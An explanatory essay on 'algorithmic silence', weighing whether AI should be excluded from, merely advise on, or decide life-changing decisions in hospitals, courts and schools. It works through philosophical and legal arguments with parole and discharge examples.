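# Algorithmic silence: AI that informs but does not override human judgement in healthcare, law and education

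## What does "algorithmic silence" mean?

Algorithmic silence means deliberately limiting the part an artificial intelligence (AI) system plays in a decision about a person. In its strong form, called exclusion, the system gives no output on the decision. In its weaker form, the system may inform the person responsible, who keeps the final say, meaning the authority to decide the outcome whatever the system recommends. The principle matters most in hospitals, courts and schools, where staff make decisions that can change the course of someone's life and software can now score patients, defendants and pupils.

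Suppose a doctor must decide whether to send a 78-year-old woman recovering from pneumonia home today or keep her in hospital for two more nights. Under exclusion, the hospital uses no software for this decision. The doctor examines her, reads the chart, asks the nurses how she managed the stairs and finds out whether anyone will be at home. If the software has an advisory role, the doctor does all of this and also sees a risk score, a number estimating how likely a person is to have a given outcome, in this case a relapse within 30 days. The screen may also show a suggestion to keep her in, which the doctor can reject. In a decisional role, the software's output determines whether she goes home. For instance, the hospital might set its records system to block the discharge order for any score above 15%.

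Software can take on a decisional role without anyone assigning it one. Suppose the doctor formally decides but routinely signs whatever the screen suggests because the ward is full. The output then settles the outcome about as firmly as a blocked form would. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) repeats a warning that people often "rubber stamp" a decision prepared by an algorithm because they lack time, context or skill, and adds that some follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence points against it, also makes rubber-stamping more likely.

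### Penn's case for exclusion

Jonnie Penn, a historian of science at Cambridge, introduced the phrase in its strong form in "Algorithmic Silence: A Call to Decomputerize", an article in the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021). He defined it as the "deliberate exclusion of highly abstract digital decision systems from human decision-making environments".

Penn's demand to "decomputerize" is aimed largely at fellow academics and activists who criticise technology companies. Many of them accept that digital decision tools are coming and try to make them fairer. Penn thinks this concedes too much, because a society that runs on complicated digital systems needs specialists to explain, audit and repair them, and citizens end up deferring to these unelected specialists. A critic who proposes another audit joins those specialists. Penn would rather critics refuse this dependence,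 at least in some areas of life, so that people can take part in decisions without first having to understand the software.

The argument for refusal starts from the fact that every physical system, computers included, wears out and goes wrong, so no automated system runs without people to look after it. Penn then lists five kinds of work that automation creates and that its sellers seldom count. Ghost work is low-paid piecework that platforms present as the output of a machine. For example, 49,000 people in 167 countries spent two and a half years labelling the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition. Technical debt is the repair work that builds up when programmers release poor code. Intellectual debt, a term Penn takes from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, builds up when people rely on answers that work without knowing why. The fourth kind is criticism.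 Submissions to one academic conference on the fairness of algorithms rose from 73 in 2018 to 290 in 2020, and the public pays for much of that research. The last kind is the unpaid effort of ordinary users, who scan their own groceries, prove to websites that they are human and try to clear their names after a system has made a mistake about them.

Each of these burdens looks trivial on its own. Penn compares them to carbon emissions, which each polluter could treat as somebody else's problem until the total became dangerous. These burdens use up time, so people who spend their days servicing digital systems have less of it left to think about how else they might organise their affairs.

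Exclusion is meant to shift the burden of proof. At present, critics must show that a system does harm after an institution has installed it. Under algorithmic silence, enthusiasts must show beforehand why the system should be adopted at all, and that it works without badly paid people cleaning up after it. Developers and their backers then bear the costs of experimentation. Penn is not asking for a world without computers. He says plainly that silence alone is not harmony, and compares it to the rests in written music, which a tune needs but cannot be made of entirely.

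The article is much less definite about which decisions need the silence. Its main examples are the bans on facial recognition that several American cities passed, and European rules on working time and the "right to disconnect", which protect workers' rest from telework. These are an odd pair, because facial recognition identifies people, sometimes with grave consequences, while a right to ignore work email after hours has little to do with decisions about anyone. Penn groups them because in both cases a regulator has made it irrelevant whether software could make the activity more efficient. He describes healthcare and democratic government as especially sensitive to values, but he offers no test for which decisions call for exclusion. He concedes in a parenthesis that algorithmic silence "could also be abused", but does not say how. An agency could, for example, reject an auditable score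 to protect the habits of officials whom outsiders cannot audit.

Drawing on the physician Eric Topol, Penn cites a study of 60,000 caregiver visits in which extra time with staff was the most reliable way to reduce hospital readmissions. One additional minute with an expert cut a patient's probability of readmission by 18%, and a minute with a nurse cut it by 13%. This is a good reason to give the patient with pneumonia more of the doctor's time, but a weaker reason to switch off the risk score, since a hospital could keep the score and add the minute. Penn also reports that burnout among physicians fell from 53% to 13% when the computer was removed from the examination room and human assistants came in to support the doctors. Both changes happened at once, so the assistants may account for most of the drop.

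### The weaker rule and its other names

Penn would not be satisfied with a system that advises while a person decides. A score that the doctor is free to ignore still needs people to label its data and maintain its code, and someone now also has to judge whether its advice is good. People who defend this weaker rule usually worry instead about who answers for the result. The Star's *AI can recommend; humans must decide* (2026), a letter to a Malaysian newspaper, gives the example of a patient in intensive care. The letter says that the machine may predict "with remarkable precision", but that it does not stand beside the family or live with what follows, so a human has to accept the consequences.

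Versions of this rule appear in all three sectors. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) collects official examples. The child welfare department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives its staff predictions to inform their choice of which cases to investigate, and describes human oversight as an essential safeguard. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk score for people in the criminal justice system, wrote that staff should "override the computed risk as appropriate". Here, "override" means that a person departs from the system's output. Companies that sell risk scores have their own reason to like such a rule, since it leaves the customer's staff to take the blame for a bad outcome.

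A feature in The Nation (2026) that is critical of legal AI reports that even the technology's promoters say it should never fully replace human judges. In education, the caution sometimes goes further. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It’s an Ethical Position* describes the reservations of one academic, Dr Kwan, about letting AI make or "strongly influence" decisions on students' progress. Kwan argues that such systems draw on past evaluations and the judgements contained in them, and build in assumptions about what counts as success. Objecting to strong influence moves from the weaker rule towards exclusion, because a recommendation can strongly influence teachers even when they keep their formal authority.

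None of these writers calls the rule "algorithmic silence", and no published text seems to use the phrase in that sense. The idea is widespread, but officials tend to write of "human oversight" and engineers of a "human in the loop". The closest term is "algorithmic resignation". *Algorithmic Resignation* proposes that organisations deliberately withdraw or limit AI assistance in particular situations and build those limits into the software. "Abstention" is a narrower term for a system withholding its output in a single case, usually because it is uncertain.

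The vaguer slogans can hide the choice between excluding AI from a decision and letting it advise. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, found it unclear what would violate the *human control principle* promoted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of technology, since any decision an AI system makes was handed to it by a person. For him, the remaining question was which decisions people consciously choose to let machines make. By that standard, even the blocked discharge order is under human control, provided that the hospital's managers chose the 15% limit on purpose. An article from the Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, describes the same gap in the assessments that government agencies must complete before they use AI. An agency has to explain the system's purpose, check the data, analyse the costs and obtain an independent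 review, but it can do all of this without asking whether AI belongs in the decision.

### Unrelated uses of the phrase

Gerard Bruijl uses "algorithmic silence" in a different sense, to mean government secrecy about the use of AI in defence, intelligence and domestic security. A government could keep that secrecy while giving its AI systems as large a role as it liked.

Others write about silence as part of human conversation. Kafaee, Kouchakzadeh and Gharibzadeh (2022), in *Silence*, point out that a person can promise, refuse or threaten by not answering, and complain that AI research has ignored this. *The Many Forms of Silence* (2026) makes a similar complaint about medicine, where a pause or an omission may reveal the diagnosis. These claims about what machines cannot do do not by themselves settle what role a machine should have, but they give a reason to keep the doctor at the bedside.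 If the woman with pneumonia hesitates when the doctor asks whether she can cope at home, her hesitation will probably never enter the record that the software uses to calculate her score.

### Prediction, recommendation and decision

The line between informing and deciding depends on the difference between a prediction, a recommendation and a decision, which the literature often conflates. A prediction estimates what will happen, such as a 20% chance that a patient will relapse. A recommendation names an action, such as keeping her in hospital. A decision determines what happens to her. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of how people and computers work together, describes "AI-advised" decision-making as an arrangement in which the user receives a recommended action and then either carries it out or does something else. It adds that in simple cases the recommendation may just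 be a predicted result. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* goes further and uses "decision" for any output of an algorithm, so even a risk score would qualify. This usage is harmless for a spam filter, where the output and the outcome are the same thing, but for a patient it leaves out the step the debate is about, in which someone decides how to act on the score.

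Penn distrusts the word "prediction" because he holds that most software described as predictive finds correlations in past events. He prefers "detect", a colleague's suggestion. The evidence he quotes comes from a survey of attempts to forecast elections from Twitter posts, which is weak support for a conclusion about medicine. A hospital can test whether a score predicts relapse by recording it on the day of discharge and then tracking which patients return.

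Suppose the score passes that test. A 20% risk then means that about 20 of every 100 patients with records like hers relapse. To decide whether she should stay, someone still has to compare the harm of a relapse at home (H) with the harm of two more nights in hospital (S). S includes the risk of infection, the loss of strength from lying in bed, her own wish to leave and the needs of whoever is waiting for the bed. If the extra nights were certain to prevent a relapse, keeping her would be the better choice whenever 0.2 × H is greater than S. Two doctors who accept the same prediction can therefore make different decisions. If S is set to 1, a doctor who thinks a relapse is ten times as bad as the stay gets 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is greater than 1, and keeps her. Another, who thinks it is only three times as bad, gets 0.6 and sends her home.

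In practice the extra nights will not prevent every relapse, which creates a second gap. Suppose they would lower her risk from 20% to 15%. The benefit of staying is then 0.05 × H, and even the doctor who thinks a relapse is ten times as bad should discharge her, since 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than 1. The score gives the 20% but usually not the 15%, because estimating what would happen under a different treatment is a separate and harder problem than estimating what will happen under the usual one. A commentary in AJMC (2025), a managed care journal, makes the ethical half of this point by distinguishing judgement about what should happen from the detection of patterns.

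People do not always distinguish information from a recommendation when they read a score. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models decision-makers who treat a risk score as an implied recommendation even though its designers did not intend it as one. For example, a doctor who sees "20%" in red may well read it as advice to keep the patient in hospital.

When software issues a recommendation, somebody has already weighed the possible outcomes against each other. Keeping every patient with a predicted relapse risk above 15% in hospital for two more nights makes sense only if a relapse is at least 6.7 times as bad as the extra stay (1 divided by 0.15), and more than that if the stay prevents only some relapses. An engineer or a hospital manager may have chosen that ratio, perhaps without writing it down, while the patient might consider a relapse only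 three times as bad.

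## Why should a person decide if a machine predicts better?

Patients and defendants are harmed by wrong decisions, so they have good reason to want whichever decider is right most often, human or not. The philosopher James Moor gave an early version of this argument in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He argued that decisions about people should serve basic human goals such as saving life and reducing suffering, and that only testing can show whether a computer or a person serves those goals better in a given kind of decision. He concluded that where the computer does better, people have a strong moral reason to let it decide.

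Moor rejected a rule much like the human final say, that computers should never make decisions people cannot override. He imagined a country in which computers drive the cars, far fewer people die on the roads, and the accident rate soars whenever passengers take over. He thought it would be better there to remove the passengers' controls. He also rejected a rule that people should keep any decision they want to make themselves, because he thought that wish mattered little compared with the lives a better diagnosis would save. The only decisions he reserved for people on principle were those about basic goals and values, and about which of them come first.

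Defendants also have a claim to consistent treatment. *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, a legal thought experiment, begins with a computer that always makes the same decision given the same facts. Two people with identical records would get identical treatment in any courtroom. But consistency is worth little without accuracy, since a program that ruled against every defendant would be perfectly consistent.

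A case that favours the machine is a good test of the arguments for letting a person decide. Suppose the law releases a prisoner who has served his minimum term unless he would commit another violent crime within two years. A judge hears 1,000 of these cases and gets 200 wrong, while software gets 100 wrong. Half of each one's mistakes keep a harmless man in prison and half release a dangerous one, so the judge wrongly keeps 100 men inside and the software 50. If the next hearing is a year away, choosing the judge means that harmless men spend a combined 50 more years in prison. It also releases 50 more men who go on to commit violent crimes. No real court could count its mistakes this way, because nobody can observe whether a man kept in prison would have been harmless if released, but the example assumes the figures are known. Penn's complaint about the hidden labour behind automation would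 have to be very serious to justify those 50 years. The arguments below rest on other grounds.

### Bearing the moral weight

Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that software would wrong these prisoners even if it made no mistakes at all. Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When a decision could change the course of someone's life, respect for that person requires a moral agent who grasps what the decision means for them and takes responsibility for it.
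2. An AI system cannot do this, however accurate it is.
3. So handing the decision to an AI system fails to respect the person, even when human experts would have reached the same answer.

This respect is what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls "recognition respect", which people can demand simply because they are human moral agents. Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University, thinks it requires somebody to "bear the moral weight". A judge does so by endorsing a sentence for a particular defendant, knowing what it will do to his life, whereas a clerk who reads out a computer's verdict does not. She argues that software could not take the judge's place because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share the vulnerability from which compassion grows. Even if a future system could bear the weight, she doubts that people should hand it over, because judges and doctors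 already have duties to the people in front of them.

One of the 50 harmless men, who spends another year in prison because a judge misread him, could fairly object that a correct decision mattered more to him than any other form of respect. Susienka identifies a loss but does not show that it outweighs a year of someone's life, and she accepts that people may sometimes decide that AI is the best option. She would also let people have an AI judge if they want one, for instance because courts in their country have a history of bias against people like them.

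Susienka's argument passes the test as a real reason to let the judge decide, and it supports a demanding kind of final say. Its first premise doesn't require the judge to work without the software's forecast. A judge could read the forecast, study the file, listen to the prisoner and then adopt the forecast's conclusion as their own. She doubts, however, that merely being able to override the software would be enough. She expects psychological pressure and the push for efficiency to make judges conform, and she thinks that putting software between them and the decision would weaken their sense of responsibility. If she is right about those pressures, only excluding the software would secure what she wants. Experiments can help to settle whether she is right.

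Susienka also objects that statistical systems judge people by their postcode or their parents' behaviour, when each person deserves "a judgment about my case". She goes too far in claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual from probability. If that were true, a judge's experience of earlier prisoners would be worthless too. Her objection works better as a point about missing facts. The prisoner may have a job waiting at his brother's garage that nobody has entered in his record. He therefore needs a hearing, although a clerk could add what he says to the software's input.

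How people learn of a decision also matters. In *The untouchables for AI*, Villegas-Galaviz and Fernández-Fernández call it "nonsense" to refuse a tool that makes diagnosis more precise. But they object to Amazon's use of software to rate and fire drivers, who learn from an automated email that they have lost their jobs. The two writers want the people affected to have a voice and to receive respectful attention. A manager who met each driver in person could provide some of this while the software still chose whom to fire. Susienka would not accept that arrangement, because the manager would only be reporting the software's output.

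Her remaining argument is about the people who hand decisions over. Following the philosopher John Dewey, she holds that citizens need to take "effective responsibility" for their society, and that they lose the capacity for it when they stop exercising it. She draws on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to obey it. Her examples include people who defied the Fugitive Slave Act and juries that acquitted defendants against the law. A judge who had to refuse parole to one frightened man after another might come to think the two-year rule was cruel, whereas software would keep applying it. This is a good reason to keep people looking at real cases, but a poor reason to let the less accurate decider settle all 1,000 of them, because 50 harmless men would then stay in prison partly so that judges could keep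 exercising their moral judgement.

### The dignity of judges and other professionals

Susienka thinks that handing over such decisions degrades the people who do it as well as the people they judge. Alejandro Tamez and John Symons (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, think this confuses two kinds of dignity. Every human being has intrinsic dignity, which others can fail to honour but no technology can reduce. Judges also have a social dignity that comes with their office and can rise or fall. AI threatens this social dignity, and Tamez and Symons expect the same threat to affect teachers and doctors.

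Tamez and Symons start from the premise that judges earn their standing largely by weighing evidence and giving reasons that others can examine. They argue that judges who rely on ready-made answers, particularly from systems they do not understand, give fewer reasons of their own and may lose the skill of reasoning about the law. The public would then have less reason to respect judges or accept their rulings. Tamez and Symons conclude that AI should support a judge's reasoning without replacing it.

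As a claim about status, this fails the test. Judges have standing for the benefit of the people who come before the court, and a prisoner has no duty to stay in his cell to preserve a judge's standing. Tamez and Symons nearly concede this when they say that a decline in the dignity of some roles might be a good thing. They also grant, for the sake of argument, that AI can reduce bias and noise (random variation between decisions) in the courts.

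The argument about reasons is stronger, because an explanation gives a losing party something to appeal against and the next court something to follow or reject, and neither benefit depends on anyone's prestige. But it supports giving judges the final say only if they write their own reasons. A judge could use an accurate forecast as one of those reasons, as a doctor might cite a blood test. Tamez and Symons see a danger, however, in calling the forecast mere advice. Judges continued to rely heavily on the US federal sentencing guidelines after the Supreme Court made them advisory.

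### Human reasoning is opaque too

Anyone who defends judges as givers of reasons has to show that the reasons they give are the real ones. Vojko Strahovnik, in a chapter of *Beyond Algorithms* (2025), sets out the objection, which defenders of AI call the double-standard argument:

1. Human decision-making is not properly transparent.
2. Without some relevant difference between them, people should not hold AI to a higher standard than they hold each other.
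3. There is no relevant difference.
4. So nobody should demand full transparency from AI, or worry too much when it is missing.

Work in psychology supports the first premise. According to Jonathan Haidt's "social intuitionist" model, most moral judgements arise from quick intuitions, and people construct their reasons afterwards to persuade others. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber similarly hold that people are unaware of much of their own intuitive inference. On this view, a judge who explains why they refused parole may, in good faith, be inventing an account of how they reached the decision.

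Strahovnik, a philosopher at the University of Ljubljana, accepts the second and third premises but thinks this picture of people is too bleak. He prefers chromatic rationalism, the theory that many reasons affect a judgement without coming to mind at the time. A judge might feel uneasy about a prisoner's answer and realise only later, when a colleague asks, that it contradicted a letter in the file. The letter was a reason all along, and the judge has recovered it rather than made it up. People are therefore partly transparent, and Strahovnik would ask the same of AI. He proposes that an opaque system suggest a decision and a second, explainable system check it. Where they conflict, staff could investigate, or the explainable decision could prevail.

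This reply is weak in practice because a recovered reason and an invented one may sound exactly alike, and Strahovnik gives no way for a prisoner to tell which he has heard. His two-system scheme could also reduce accuracy. If the explainable system made 150 mistakes in the 1,000 cases and always prevailed, 50 of the correct decisions gained over the judge would be lost.

Other critics could attack the third premise. Tamez and Symons point out that courts already tolerate some secrecy, since juries deliberate in private and judges do not explain every ruling. They think this differs from an opaque algorithm because people trust the procedure and can identify who was responsible. Software also differs in scale, because a fault in a widely used program affects prisoners across the country, while one judge's prejudice affects the people in one courtroom. But auditors can look for the fault by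 running the software on thousands of old cases, which they cannot do with a judge.

Moor's account of competence helps with this disagreement. He thought that where the standard of success is clear, a good record matters more than an explanation. If a gambler keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters that he cannot explain how. Where the standard is fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays, there may be no clear record of right and wrong answers, so the reasons become the main evidence. The imaginary parole law has a clear standard, so the software's record is a strong argument for using it. But a prisoner cannot tell from a record of 900 correct decisions out of 1,000 whether his own case is one of the 100 errors. To find out, he needs to know what counted against him, whether a human judge or the software decided. Opacity is therefore a reason to require grounds for appeal from both,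 but a weak reason to exclude only the machine.

### Decisions in the public's name

A prison holds people on behalf of the whole public, so the public has a stake in how courts decide. Building on this, Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel (2024) argue in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* that some decisions have value and legitimacy only if officials make them in the public's name. This requires the decisions to be transparent and open to public participation and challenge. Algorithms often fail these conditions, they argue, so extensive use of AI in public institutions distances citizens from decisions that ought to be theirs. They call the failure structural, meaning that they do not expect better engineering to remove it. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) addresses the same concern, examining whether decisions that public bodies base on machine learning can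 be truly "public".

A defender of the software could answer that the public can act through its legislature. Parliament might debate the parole system for a year, publish the code, hold hearings for prisoners and their victims, and then adopt the software by statute. Citizens would have more influence over that choice than they now have over how any one judge thinks. Some might welcome it. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of the Europeans questioned supported replacing some legislators with AI. Juries are a further difficulty, because they give verdicts in the public's name but deliberate in secret, so they would do badly on transparency.

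How well this answer works depends on the software. If the parole system adds up six published points for age and past convictions, a citizen can follow it about as easily as a sentencing table, and its failure hardly looks structural. If it is a neural network with millions of adjustable values, Parliament could publish them all and still not enable anyone to dispute a particular result. The argument still holds against such software, despite its lower error rate, because accuracy is not one of the three conditions.

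This argument supports giving the final say in public institutions to officials who can defend each decision openly. It still allows the use of forecasts, since a judge can consider one in public and explain why it did or did not persuade them. The argument does not apply to a private hospital, which does not discharge patients on behalf of the public.

### Judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to go further and keep computers out of some decisions altogether. His 1966 program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, and the intimate details that people confided to it shocked him. According to Just Tech's summary, the central contrast in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* is between deciding, which a programmer can turn into computation, and choosing, which is the product of judgement and can take in emotions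 and other things that nobody can express as numbers.

In passages quoted in David Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum agreed that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and even that some would be correct, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He argued that certain tasks demand wisdom, that nobody yet knows how to make a computer wise, and that people therefore ought not to give computers those tasks now. That conclusion is provisional, because people might later learn how to make a computer wise, whereas "always and necessarily" applies to every possible computer.

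Weizenbaum defended the permanent claim in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his reply to a fellow AI pioneer's harsh review of the book. He set no upper limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but he thought its intelligence would still be alien to part of human life, because it would learn about the world from experiences unlike those of a human child.

Moor replied that an outsider can still be competent. A visiting doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who grew up there, and a computer that can never catch an infection may be very good at choosing antibiotics. He also found the word "bases" ambiguous. If Weizenbaum meant the computer's inner workings, people seldom know those of a human expert either. If he meant its justifications, a computer might one day offer excellent ones. Moor's example was MYCIN, a 1970s medical program with more than 200 rules.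 It could explain its advice on antibiotics, and experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

Weizenbaum's better argument was his reply to McCarthy, who could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that the harm a cure does matters too. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects. A high cure rate would not refute him unless someone had also measured how patients saw themselves afterwards. He had no such measurements, so his fear remains a hypothesis. If true, it would support excluding computers from therapy, because the harm would come from being treated by one at all. The argument applies only weakly to parole, because a prisoner who learns that software decided his release may feel that the court treated him as an object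 and still prefer that to another year in prison.

The contrast between judgement and calculation is more useful for showing where the phrase "errs half as often" stops making sense. Under the imaginary law, the only question is whether a man would commit a violent crime within two years, and that question has a right answer. If Parliament replaced the test with "release him when justice allows", the judge would have to weigh the man's remorse against the fear of the woman he attacked, and perhaps against the needs of his daughter. The software might still make half as many mistakes in forecasting violence, but nobody could count mistakes in that weighing, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the result, as the two doctors with the same risk score did.

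Values also affect the original law, though less visibly. Susienka gives the example of a bank that designs its credit software to avoid bad loans even if that means turning away many reliable borrowers. A developer could do something similar with parole, so that the software's 100 mistakes were 90 harmless men kept in prison and ten dangerous men released. The total would not change, but the software would release only ten more harmless men than the judge, instead of 50. Somebody has to choose between these two versions, and they cannot do so from test results alone.

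Moor would agree that people must make these value judgements, since he reserved priorities among values for them. He and Weizenbaum disagree about how often such judgements are needed. Moor thought that basic values stay fairly constant, so people could settle them and leave computers a wide range of decisions. This works much better for a law with one clear test than for a standard such as "when justice allows", where people work out the priorities case by case. For decisions under that kind of standard, the argument from judgement still supports giving a person the final say over how values are weighed, but it is not a reason to hide the forecast from that person.

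### What Arendt adds

*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) draws a similar boundary using three ideas from the political theorist Hannah Arendt. Plurality means that people meet as distinct individuals and equals. Natality is the human capacity to begin something new. Judgement means assessing a particular thing while imagining how it looks to others, so it is social even when one person does it alone.

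The article argues that algorithms should not take over decisions whose goals are still open, because such decisions require people to exchange views and sometimes change the goal, whereas algorithms sort individuals into categories and project past patterns forward. For example, the move away from treating drug addiction as a purely medical problem took political struggle and could not have come from a program trained on earlier cases. In social work, too, part of the job is to find out with the client what the help is for. The article accepts the use of algorithms where the goal is settled and success is easy to recognise, as in a game. It also warns of "algorithm creep", in which each new system looks harmless but together they leave people few occasions to decide anything jointly.

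Parts of the article are out of date. It describes AI as confined to one domain at a time, but general-purpose language models are not. It also says that trying to convince an algorithm makes no sense. A person can now argue with a chatbot and get a different answer, although this doesn't show that the chatbot has been persuaded in the sense Arendt cared about.

A judge sitting alone does not offer much plurality either, which is a more serious problem for anyone using Arendt to defend the judge. Arendt warned about bureaucracy as "rule by nobody", and the article recommends that a varied group meet face to face as equals. That points towards a panel that talks to the prisoner in parole cases under the vaguer law, but it gives little reason to reject the software under the clear law. The article accepts that other reasons, such as the need for speed in an emergency, can outweigh any of its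 criteria. It also accepts that political decision-makers should use calculators for settled facts, so its argument, too, allows machines to advise.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

Arendt's phrase "rule by nobody" also expresses a more practical fear, that after a disastrous decision there will be no one to hold responsible. The argument is that somebody must answer for a decision that does serious harm, and since software cannot ("One cannot sue a computer," as Moor put it), a person must make the decision.

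The conclusion does not follow, since people and organisations often answer for things they did not personally decide. *The Ineliminable Anchor*, by Junjie Li, Haoran Liu and colleagues (2026), describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the company had to answer for what the passenger was told even though no employee had decided it. In the parole example, the ministry of justice could take responsibility for the software, investigate complaints and compensate any man wrongly kept in prison. Moor likewise left responsibility with the people who delegate, who have to keep asking how competent the system is and why it is better than a person for the job.

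It is therefore still reasonable to demand that institutions answer for decisions, but this demand supports neither exclusion nor giving a human the final say. Susienka would say that it also misses her point, because her concern remains even when a decision is correct and there is nothing to answer for.

Putting a person in charge can even weaken accountability. Susienka quotes a 2019 study for the Council of Europe in which the legal scholar Karen Yeung warned that human supervisors may become "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone folds in a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a supervisor who has only partial control of a system, and good reasons not to intervene, takes the blame and protects the organisation and its supplier. For example, a judge might have two minutes per file and a screen that displays "refuse". If a released man kills someone, the newspapers will print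 the judge's name, and the ministry that set the two-minute limit may escape attention.

Li and colleagues say that a person really decides only if they have evidence, time and the power to act. They would let institutions automate routine checks after validating them, but reserve for people the authority to set and revise a system's purposes, which is close to Moor's position. If a court cannot give its judges the time and the evidence, it would be more honest to let the software decide and hold the ministry responsible.

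### What the final say costs

Most of the arguments that withstand objections support giving the judge the final say, so it matters how much this would harm the prisoners. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the two will disagree in 260 of the 1,000 cases. The software will be right in 180 of these and the judge in 80. In another 20 cases, both will be wrong.

A judge who always follows the software makes 100 mistakes and adds nothing to its decisions, while one who always follows their own view makes 200, the same as without the software. To do better than the software, the judge must override it only in some cases where they disagree, and be right in more than half of those. For example, 30 good overrides and 10 bad ones would reduce the total to 80 mistakes, but 10 good and 30 bad would raise it to 120. Judges who picked their overrides at random from the disagreements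 would be right only 31% of the time (80 divided by 260), so they would need some sense of when to trust themselves, perhaps because the prisoner had told them something that was not in the file.

Giving judges the final say therefore need not harm the prisoners, provided that judges use it rarely and well. Excluding the model under the clear law would certainly cause 100 extra mistakes. To justify exclusion, its supporters would have to show that advice does some harm that a careful judge cannot avoid, as Weizenbaum feared for therapy. Villegas-Galaviz and Fernández-Fernández suggest one such harm when they say that judges often find it difficult to contradict a model. If that difficulty were severe enough, judges would have the right to overrule the model but would not use it in practice.

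Another possibility is to let each prisoner choose whether the judge or the software decides his case. This fits Susienka's argument, because the respect she describes is owed to the person judged, and she would not prevent people from choosing an AI judge. It fits Dorfman and Harel's argument poorly, because a prisoner cannot give up the public's claim to author its own decisions. It would also give dangerous prisoners a reason to choose the less accurate decider. If 700 of the 1,000 men are harmless, a harmless man's chance of wrongly staying in prison is one in seven with the judge and one in 14 with the software, so he should choose the software. A man who intends to attack someone again has a one in three chance of being released by the judge and a one in six chance with the software, so he should choose the judge.

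## Which medical decisions should stay with people?

Medical decisions involve both facts and values. A biopsy can usually settle whether a scan shows a tumour, but whether treatment is worth the pain and the months in hospital depends on what the patient cares about. This suggests leaving the factual questions to software and the rest to people, though that works better for some decisions than for others, because a single line on a doctor's screen can contain answers to both kinds of question.

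### Triage and diagnosis

Triage means deciding how long each patient can safely wait to see a doctor. Hospitals use AI for part of this work, letting it move urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. The software does more than advise, even though the radiologist still reads every scan, because the order of the queue affects how long each patient waits. If each scan takes five minutes, the sixtieth scan waits almost five hours, which may be too long for a patient with a bleed in the brain.

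Amelie Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, considers it riskier to rely on tools that speed up work than on tools that improve diagnosis. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, holds that clinicians remain responsible for whatever a sorting tool misses. She cites tests in which AI models failed to detect up to two thirds of critical injuries, and says that models trained on old records often perform poorly on patients with abnormal vital signs, the people triage is meant to find. This is a good reason to let any nurse move a patient up the queue, but it doesn't justify going back to reading scans in order of arrival, which would also leave some urgent cases at the back.

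Triage also involves a choice of values when there are too few beds. A hospital can give the last intensive care bed to the sickest patient or to the one most likely to benefit, and data about the patients can't show which policy is fairer. People should choose the policy, even if software then applies it.

The case for letting software decide is strongest in diagnosis. Berz accepts that AI has outperformed human experts at reading mammograms and detecting ovarian cancer on ultrasound, and notes that Microsoft's diagnostic system far outscored physicians on difficult cases. Moor's argument that the better decision-maker should decide applies well here, because a biopsy or the later course of the illness often shows who was right.

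Berz would still leave the diagnosis to the doctor, partly because someone has to interpret a suspicious patch on a scan in light of the patient's history. She adds that software that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. That is true, but patients seldom know whether their doctor is better than average, and a hospital could find out by comparing each radiologist's record with the software's. If the software outperformed every radiologist, her second reason would no longer hold.

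Doctors can also misread a correct result. Berz gives the example of mammograms for women without symptoms, about 1% of whom have breast cancer. The test detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. A woman who tests positive therefore has about a 9% chance of having cancer (9 out of 98). A doctor who confuses this figure with the 90% detection rate may tell her that she almost certainly has it. Software that printed "9%" next to the result would prevent this mistake, which is a reason to give software more of the factual work.

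Even so, the people who run the screening programme have to decide how suspicious a scan must look before the software flags it, and so how many unnecessary biopsies they will accept for each extra cancer found. They can make that decision once and publish it, so the need for it doesn't justify letting a radiologist overrule the software case by case.

### Choosing a treatment

Software can help doctors treat patients without recommending a treatment. Lawton, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, compared six ways a system could support a doctor during a consultation. Some only displayed relevant information, and others recommended an action. In the most automated, the system dealt with the patient outside the consultation room, and the clinician later approved or vetoed its decision.

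Lawton and colleagues asked experienced British clinicians to hold mock consultations with actors, using a prototype that simulated an AI tool. Their decisions included whether to move a patient with diabetes to insulin and whether to advise a pregnant woman to have a caesarean section. Both the clinicians and the actors worried about what would happen when the clinician and the software disagreed, and both expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. Because the patients were played by actors, the study is better evidence about how clinicians feel than about which design is best for patients. The researchers conclude that developers should stop making recommendations the default. They note that the most successful medical AI so far has drawn doctors' attention to important data, and that systems that recommend treatments have done worse in real hospitals than in the laboratory.

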